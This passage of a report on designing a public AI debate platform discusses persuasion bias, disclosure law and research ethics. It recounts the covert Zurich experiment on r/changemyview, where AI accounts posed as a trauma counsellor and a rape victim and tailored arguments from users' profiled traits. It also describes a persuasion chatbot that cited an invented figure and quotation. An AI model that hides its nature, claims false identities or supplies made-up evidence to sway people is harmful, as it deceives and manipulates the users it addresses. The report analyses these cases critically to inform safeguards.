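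A provider can also change its model's behaviour overnight. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That change was easy to notice, but a bias that nobody intended could be much harder to spot, and Velez and colleagues' own eight-week experiment contains an example.

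The assistant's secret instructions were even-handed between supporters and opponents of universal basic income, but it brought up the policy more often when it was supposed to build support for it. People it was meant to move towards the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people it was meant to move away. Arguments against the policy also often began by acknowledging its benefits, while arguments for it often mentioned no drawbacks. Opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards basic income, and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and both shifts are tiny. Still, a company with millions of users could end up favouring one side even if it gave its model even-handed instructions.

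Newspaper editors and broadcasters have always had power over framing too, but a debate platform can be more open than either by publishing its instructions and letting anyone rerun a debate. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can find it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for changes. This is a good answer to worries about slanted speeches, but it doesn't help with motions the platform never offers for debate, so people outside the organisation need a way to propose them.

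### Whether users stop reasoning for themselves

A resident who uses the platform for every local issue gets three polished cases, a list of unanswered claims and, if she wants one, a verdict. She could end up better informed but less able to think of objections herself. Mill held that truth gains more from the errors of someone who studies a question independently than from correct opinions that people hold only because they avoid thinking. The finding that school pupils did worse at mathematics after unrestricted AI help is a reason to take this risk seriously.

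On the other hand, almost everyone gets their political arguments from somebody else. A debate also leaves more work to the user than a chatbot that simply answers, because she has to weigh three cases that contradict one another. The practice tools described earlier make her supply one of them herself. None of the debate experiments described so far followed regular users for months to see how well they reasoned alone, so the size of the danger is unknown.

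The organiser can reduce this risk with little effort. Before the first rebuttals appear, the program could ask the resident to write one objection to each opening, then show her which of her objections the debaters also raised and which they missed. The program should hide any model verdict until she has given her own. For regular users, every fifth session could begin with a new motion and no debaters, and the organiser could compare these unaided attempts over time. If they get worse, the platform is doing harm that a satisfaction survey would not detect.

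### Speaking for living people

Eventually a user will ask for a simulated debate between the mayor and the head of the local chamber of commerce. The request is reasonable, since the user may have to vote for or against the mayor and want to know how the mayor would answer the question about the nurse. A model given all of the mayor's speeches might represent her views more fairly than her opponents do. Satirists have written invented speech for politicians for centuries, and a label could make clear that the speech is simulated.

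When the mayor has never addressed a question, the model has to guess her position. Its guess will sound as confident as its account of what she has actually said, and anyone who posts a screenshot can crop out the label. The rule against conceding makes this worse, since a simulated mayor would keep defending points on which the real one has compromised. She would be harmed by a debate she never agreed to take part in.

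Using the mayor's name also adds little to the debate. It lends an argument authority without giving any reason to accept it, which is why El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresented identity among the features that make deception possible. A debater can instead quote the mayor's public statements, with a source and date, and say when she has taken no position. If she wants a simulated version of herself in the debate, she can approve its speeches beforehand, as she would a spokesperson's.

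Invented speakers cause similar trouble. A debater that writes "as a disabled driver, I would be trapped at home" is claiming an experience that no model has had. It should instead cite what disabled drivers have said. False claims of personal experience were central to the best-known scandal in this field.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts argue with users of r/changemyview who believed they were talking to people. Users there award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, says they assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender,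 age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the models drafted 16 replies and a model judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The account usually posted it after about 15 minutes. Personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%. Human comments earned them 3% of the time.

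Those rates call for caution because the researchers discarded posts that had since disappeared, leaving 478 of 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives final totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. Human commenters also weren't randomly assigned to posts. Profiling users, the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no reliable benefit, since the difference between 18% and 17% could easily be chance.

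AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces a message in which the researchers defended themselves to the moderators. They wrote that the setting was ethical because users of the forum ask for arguments against their views. They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject important enough to justify it. In their abstract, they add that earlier experiments may not show how people behave in ordinary life, because the participants were paid and knew that researchers were watching.

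The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They said the researchers had also switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

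The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish, and that the ethics committee had recommended changes that were not legally binding.

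Invented identities were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal, professional or social identity, and almost two-thirds appealed to first-hand experience. A model labelled the comments, but the researchers reviewed a sample of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules alone can't solve the problem, because an AI can gain false credibility in other ways, such as through its use of outside sources. But disclosure would have dealt with much of the problem here, because few people would believe a labelled chatbot that claimed to be a trauma counsellor.

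In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may sometimes go without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. When they study a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the Reddit experiment was no longer low-risk, but admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

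The claim that no other method would work also looks weak now. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not what the assistant would argue for, and the researchers could still measure hidden persuasion over eight weeks. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a study of chatbots with hidden incentives in which participants consented beforehand and learned the truth afterwards. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), researchers worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had posted toxic comments to talk to chatbots, in an experiment that included 893 people. None of these studies reproduces a spontaneous argument between strangers, so the Zurich researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, but it didn't justify deceiving people who had come to the forum to talk to one another.

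### A chatbot that openly argues one side

In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin (2025) announced a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI could kill everyone. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and "pilling" is slang for converting someone to a belief. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, the non-profit that offers the chatbot, states its cause openly. Samin had noticed in conversations that people's questions reveal which piece of information they lack, and wanted to automate supplying it.

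One commenter asked whether the method depended on being right, or could equally persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin replied that it did, because the conversations were about valid arguments. But he worried that someone could alter the instructions to argue for anything, so he shared them only with organisations he trusted. The precaution is understandable, but it prevents users from seeing how the chatbot has been told to persuade them. The experiments on conspiracy theories also give little support to the idea that a model can persuade people only of what is true.

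Another commenter had asked the chatbot for evidence and received links that didn't work, along with a figure of 69% and a quotation that did not appear in the paper it cited. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin objected that the chatbot had also said clearly that most machine-learning researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone. He added that the site warned users about invented links and that nobody had programmed the chatbot to make up helpful numbers.

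Samin is probably right that this wasn't lying, since models invent references without anyone telling them to. But El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, even unintentionally, and a user who believed the invented quotation would be just as misled. A warning at the bottom of the page is a poor substitute for checking that a link works before showing it.

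The evidence that the chatbot changes minds is thin. The chatbot asked users how helpful an answer was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind", so the ratings mix helpfulness with persuasion. Samin reported an average of 4.46 out of 10 from 24 ratings. One of the zeros came from someone who already agreed. The fund's website displays the same average under the words "This approach works". Another commenter, who had measured the effect of articles and videos on the same subject, described a better method, in which people are asked before and after to list the events most likely to cause human extinction.

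*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* records that a commenter from a similar project on the forum LessWrong praised the chatbot but disliked having to enter an age and profession before getting a reply. The commenter also said their own team had struggled to make its chatbot curious about users' views. Answers that might show a model to be wrong are of little use when the model is meant to win someone over.

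### How an open debate compares

The three cases differ in what the user knows and in who is there to object.

| | Zurich accounts | X-risk chatbot | Car-ban debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user know it is an AI? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the user know its aim? | Only that it disagrees | Yes | Yes |
| Who can challenge its claims? | Other commenters | The user | Two opposing debaters and a fact-checker |
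| Main danger | Deception about the speaker | Unchallenged false evidence | Bias that looks like fairness |

The car-ban debate avoids the worst feature of the Zurich experiment, and its opposing debaters would have had a reason to look up the 69% figure. The case for offering such a debate seems stronger than the objections when its users are adults who choose to take part and the motion is open enough to avoid false balance.

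But a debate carries a risk that an openly partisan chatbot doesn't. Someone who visits the fund's website knows that the chatbot is there to convince her and can discount its arguments. A viewer watching three evenly timed debaters may be less sceptical, and an organiser can exploit that by quietly choosing a weak opponent or leaving out the most popular position. The organiser therefore has to publish the instructions, the definitions and the results of the side-swap audit. An organiser who is unwilling to publish these would be more honest with residents if they ran a campaign chatbot under the campaign's own name.

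## Disclosure, consent and rules for a public launch

The organiser also has legal duties. If the city is in the European Union, the main ones come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans some kinds of manipulation, and Article 50 requires people to be told when they are dealing with AI.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

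1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

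The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the prohibition can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. But the fourth condition, significant harm, excludes most of what could go wrong in a debate. Suppose the debater for the ban invents a night bus service. If the nurse sells her car because of it, she has lost money and perhaps her way of getting to work, which might count as significant harm. If she only votes for the ban because of it, significant harm is much harder to establish. The report lists the relevant kinds of harm as financial, physical and psychological, and notes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in this sense.

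The European Commission also wants the ban read narrowly, partly because the fines are high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which, in the words quoted by DLA Piper (2025), "appeals to reason and emotions, but explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". Telling the resident that each debater has an assigned position therefore also has some legal value.

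The ban also doesn't cover a system that misleads people by accidentally making things up, provided its supplier has warned them that this can happen. Such a warning may protect the organiser, but it doesn't undo the harm to someone who has already acted on a false claim, like the nurse who sold her car.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. It added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The bans cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so they don't affect a text debate about cars.

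### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it as a whole, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The amendment delayed only the duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market by 2 August. The delay did not cover chatbots' duty to identify themselves, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The delay ended on 2 December 2026, so a platform that opens now has to meet every part of the article.

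The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they are the most detailed account of what the article requires. A public authority that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the provider, so a council may not be able to leave disclosure to the company whose model it uses. For the car-ban platform, the duties would be roughly these:

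| What the organiser does | What Article 50 requires |
|---|---|
| Lets a resident question the debaters | A clear notice, by the first exchange at the latest, that they are AI |
| Generates speeches | A machine-readable mark that identifies the text as AI-generated |
| Shows a transcript only to the resident who started the debate | No further label for public-interest text |
| Publishes a transcript on the council's website | A visible label, unless a person reviews the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility |
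| Imitates the mayor's voice realistically | A visible or audible label for a deep fake |

A line in the terms of use, calling the moderator an "assistant", or a general statement that "services on this website use AI" isn't enough to meet the first duty. The duty has an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the European Commission limits it to cases with almost no doubt and rules it out for systems open to a general public that includes children or people who know little about AI. A site called "AI Debates" should therefore display the notice. The moderator needs one too, because a resident might well assume that a council officer is choosing the questions.

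The exception for published transcripts applies only if a human reviewer has checked the facts. Automated review doesn't count, so the model that labels debaters' claims can't do the checking. The exception no longer applies if a model changes the substance after the reviewer has approved the transcript. Labelling every transcript is simpler than meeting these conditions.

Systems that exist solely for scientific research are exempt. A university could probably use this exemption for a closed trial of the car-ban debate, but not once it opens the same system to the public. Researchers must still meet ethical standards, so the exemption would not have settled the objections to the Zurich experiment. Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of the two.

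### Votes as political data

The resident's votes before and after the debate are sensitive information. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, unless an exception applies. For a debate platform, the most practical exception is the user's explicit consent. She has to be able to refuse, so the debate should open whether or not she lets the platform record her votes.

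The organiser can also avoid holding most of this data. To calculate a shift, the program only needs to link two votes from the same session, and it can do this with a random code instead of a name or an account. Interjections are harder to make anonymous. If the resident writes that she works nights as a nurse at the city's only hospital, her colleagues could probably identify her, and the company that runs the model may receive every word. The organiser should warn her about this beside the text box before she types. If the platform adds speech, it must not infer her politics from her voice, because Article 5 separately bans inferring political opinions from biometric data.

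### Two American state laws

American disclosure rules vary by state. Since July 2019, California has banned using bots to mislead people about their artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law could cover a bot that poses as a person in a debate on a local ballot measure, but it doesn't seem to cover a debate held before a vote by councillors.

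Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, mainly concerns consumer transactions. If a person clearly asks whether they are dealing with generative AI, a business has to disclose that they are. A free public debate may not count as a consumer transaction. An organiser who meets the EU standard would satisfy the basic disclosure rule in both states, and could use one notice everywhere.

### What the model companies allow

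Model companies have their own rules, and some are stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad rule until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, forbids making misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive, but does not ban campaigning in general.

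A platform that gives three positions equal space isn't campaigning in the ordinary sense. But one debater's speech on its own looks like campaign material, and a group that printed leaflets using the speech for the ban could break OpenAI's rule even if the platform had not. The organiser should describe the whole format to the provider and get a written answer before launch. Companies often revise these policies, so the organiser should ask again before a referendum, when losing access to the model would do the most damage.

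OpenAI has also changed how it assesses persuasion in its own models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's plan for severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk as medium for persuasion and low for the other three. The April 2025 version of the framework removed persuasion and required any tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

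Persuasion does fit those criteria badly, since opinions usually shift gradually and can shift back. But restrictions on use and investigations deal mainly with people who misuse a model, and are less likely to reveal that it argues one side of a local dispute more persuasively when nobody is trying to misuse it. After the change, the framework no longer required a persuasion rating before a release, so an organiser has to measure the effect on its own users.

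### Does disclosure change anything?

Labeling text as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that people became less convinced of conspiracy theories after talking to a model, including those who took their partner for a person.

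Warnings of political bias do have an effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about something, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view and had instructions to be truthful. Beforehand, participants saw one of four screens:

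- **Control:** no information about bias.
- **General notice:** AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and people should not treat them as a final authority.
- **Light warning:** ChatGPT's training data leans towards the party that the participant opposes.
- **Strong warning:** the same text, plus facts that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

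Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The general notice made no detectable difference. People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued back more. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, which is a drawback for a platform built for that purpose.

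Democrats read warnings that ChatGPT leaned right and saw a photograph of Altman with Donald Trump, while Republicans read that it leaned left and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only factual information and genuine photographs, and both sets of warnings strengthened participants' belief that the model was biased against their party. An organiser who writes a bias warning can therefore give one side of the debate an advantage by choosing which facts to include.

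The experiment involved one short conversation with one model, which argued for the expert view. The warnings made people harder to correct. They might also make people harder to mislead, but the experiment didn't test that.

A notice can therefore inform users without protecting them. The AI labels informed people but did not make the messages less persuasive, and the bias warnings made people resist a truthful account. The most promising notice for a debate states the debaters' aim, because that kind of statement reduced persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Even that notice could reduce trust in good arguments as well as bad ones.

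An organiser can test whether a notice informs people by asking them about it afterwards. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, between 76% and 80% of participants remembered what the screen had told them about bias. To protect residents, the organiser needs measures that work even when someone skips the notice, such as checking claims before residents see them.

### Opening the car-ban debate

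**Consent text.** The first screen should be short enough to read in under a minute:

> Three AI debaters will argue about banning private cars from the city centre. An AI moderator will run the debate. We have told each debater to defend one position and not to concede. They are trying to persuade you, and some of their claims may be wrong. May we record which position you support before and after the debate? This is information about your political opinions. You can say no and still read the debate. If you say yes, you will get a code that lets you delete your votes within 30 days.

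The screen has separate "Yes" and "No" buttons for the recording, with neither selected in advance. Links to the debaters' full instructions and the definitions are below the buttons.

**Roles and model names.** Every speech carries a label such as "AI debater for the charge". If one model argues all three positions, the first screen can name it, because its reputation can't favour one side over another. If the models differ, the first screen lists them all, but the program reveals which model argued which position only after the second vote, as in BotBicker. The program should also withhold the results of the side-swap audit until then, because a resident who reads beforehand that the ban usually wins may support it for that reason.

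**Equal word limits.** The organiser publishes the word limits from the schedule, so that anyone can check a transcript against them.

The resident chooses one of the three positions before the openings and again after the closings. The program stores both votes with the transcript, speaking order and exact model version, since a provider's update could change the results. It also counts the people who leave before the second vote. If 10% of the ban's supporters leave early but 30% of the status quo's supporters do, the final figures will miss many of the people most likely to have found the debate unfair.

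### A threshold for review

The organiser needs to decide in advance how large a shift would trigger a review. For example, the organiser could wait until 400 residents have voted twice, then review the motion if any position has gained or lost at least five percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero. No experiment has established five points as the right threshold. A city might choose three if a referendum is close, but it would then need more votes to distinguish a shift that small from chance.

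Suppose the first 400 residents vote as follows:

| First vote | Then ban | Then charge | Then status quo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 140 | 14 | 6 | 160 |
| Charge | 30 | 104 | 6 | 140 |
| Status quo | 18 | 20 | 62 | 100 |
| Total | 188 | 138 | 74 | 400 |

The ban gains 48 supporters and loses 20, a net gain of 28, or seven percentage points. The confidence interval runs from about three to 11 points, so the organiser has to review the motion. The status quo loses 6.5 points, which would also trigger a review. The charge loses only half a point, although 70 people move to or from it.

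Chance alone would produce a net shift of at least five points only about 2% of the time, assuming each of the 68 people who switched to or from supporting the ban was equally likely to go either way. With only 50 residents, the margin of error would be around 11 points, so the organiser of a small debate should read the transcripts instead of relying on a threshold.

The seven-point shift still doesn't prove that the debate was unfair. Some residents may have opposed the ban because they thought it would cover disabled drivers, then changed their minds when they learned that it wouldn't, which is how a debate should work. The ban may also have the better case, or a fatal accident in the city centre that week may have changed people's views. Without a control group, no one can separate these explanations. A net shift of zero wouldn't prove fairness either, because a false claim for the ban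 and another for the status quo could cancel each other out.

The review therefore has to look for a cause. Suppose the reviewers find that in 100 of the 400 debates, the debater for the ban promised free night buses that the city has no plans to run, and the checker wrongly labelled the claim "supported". The ban gained a net 16 votes among the 100 residents in those debates (16 points) and 12 among the other 300 (four points). The false promise probably explains much of the difference, although those debates may have differed in other ways.

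The organiser should correct the label, publish a notice on the motion's page and count another 400 pairs of votes. If the shift is now four points, the debate can continue. If it is still seven and the reviewers find no fault, the organiser should publish the figure and leave the debate unchanged. Weakening the debater arguing for the ban until nobody changed their mind would rig the debate.

### Complaints and withdrawal

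Each speech needs a button for reporting a problem, and the page should name the person responsible for replying. A complaint about a false claim might need an answer within two working days, and one about the wording of a position within ten. A person should decide complaints, since a model from the same family as the debaters may share their mistakes. The page should also explain how to contact the public authorities. According to the European Commission, anyone with grounds to think the platform has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. Data protection authorities handle complaints about the recorded votes.

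Before launch, the organiser should publish the grounds for withdrawing a motion:

- New evidence has settled the factual question on which the motion depends.
- A debater keeps making serious false claims after two attempts to fix the problem.
- The model refuses to argue one of the positions, or keeps abandoning it.
- A review has traced a large shift to a fault that the organiser can't correct.
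- The debate exposes an identifiable person to harm, and editing the motion would not prevent it.

An unwelcome result should not be on the list of reasons for withdrawing the debate. If the council supports the ban and residents are moving towards the status quo, the council has a motive to find a fault, so people outside the council should decide. They should be especially careful in the last days before a referendum, when withdrawing the debate could influence the vote. If they withdraw it, the page should stay online with the reason, the voting figures and the transcripts that led to the decision.
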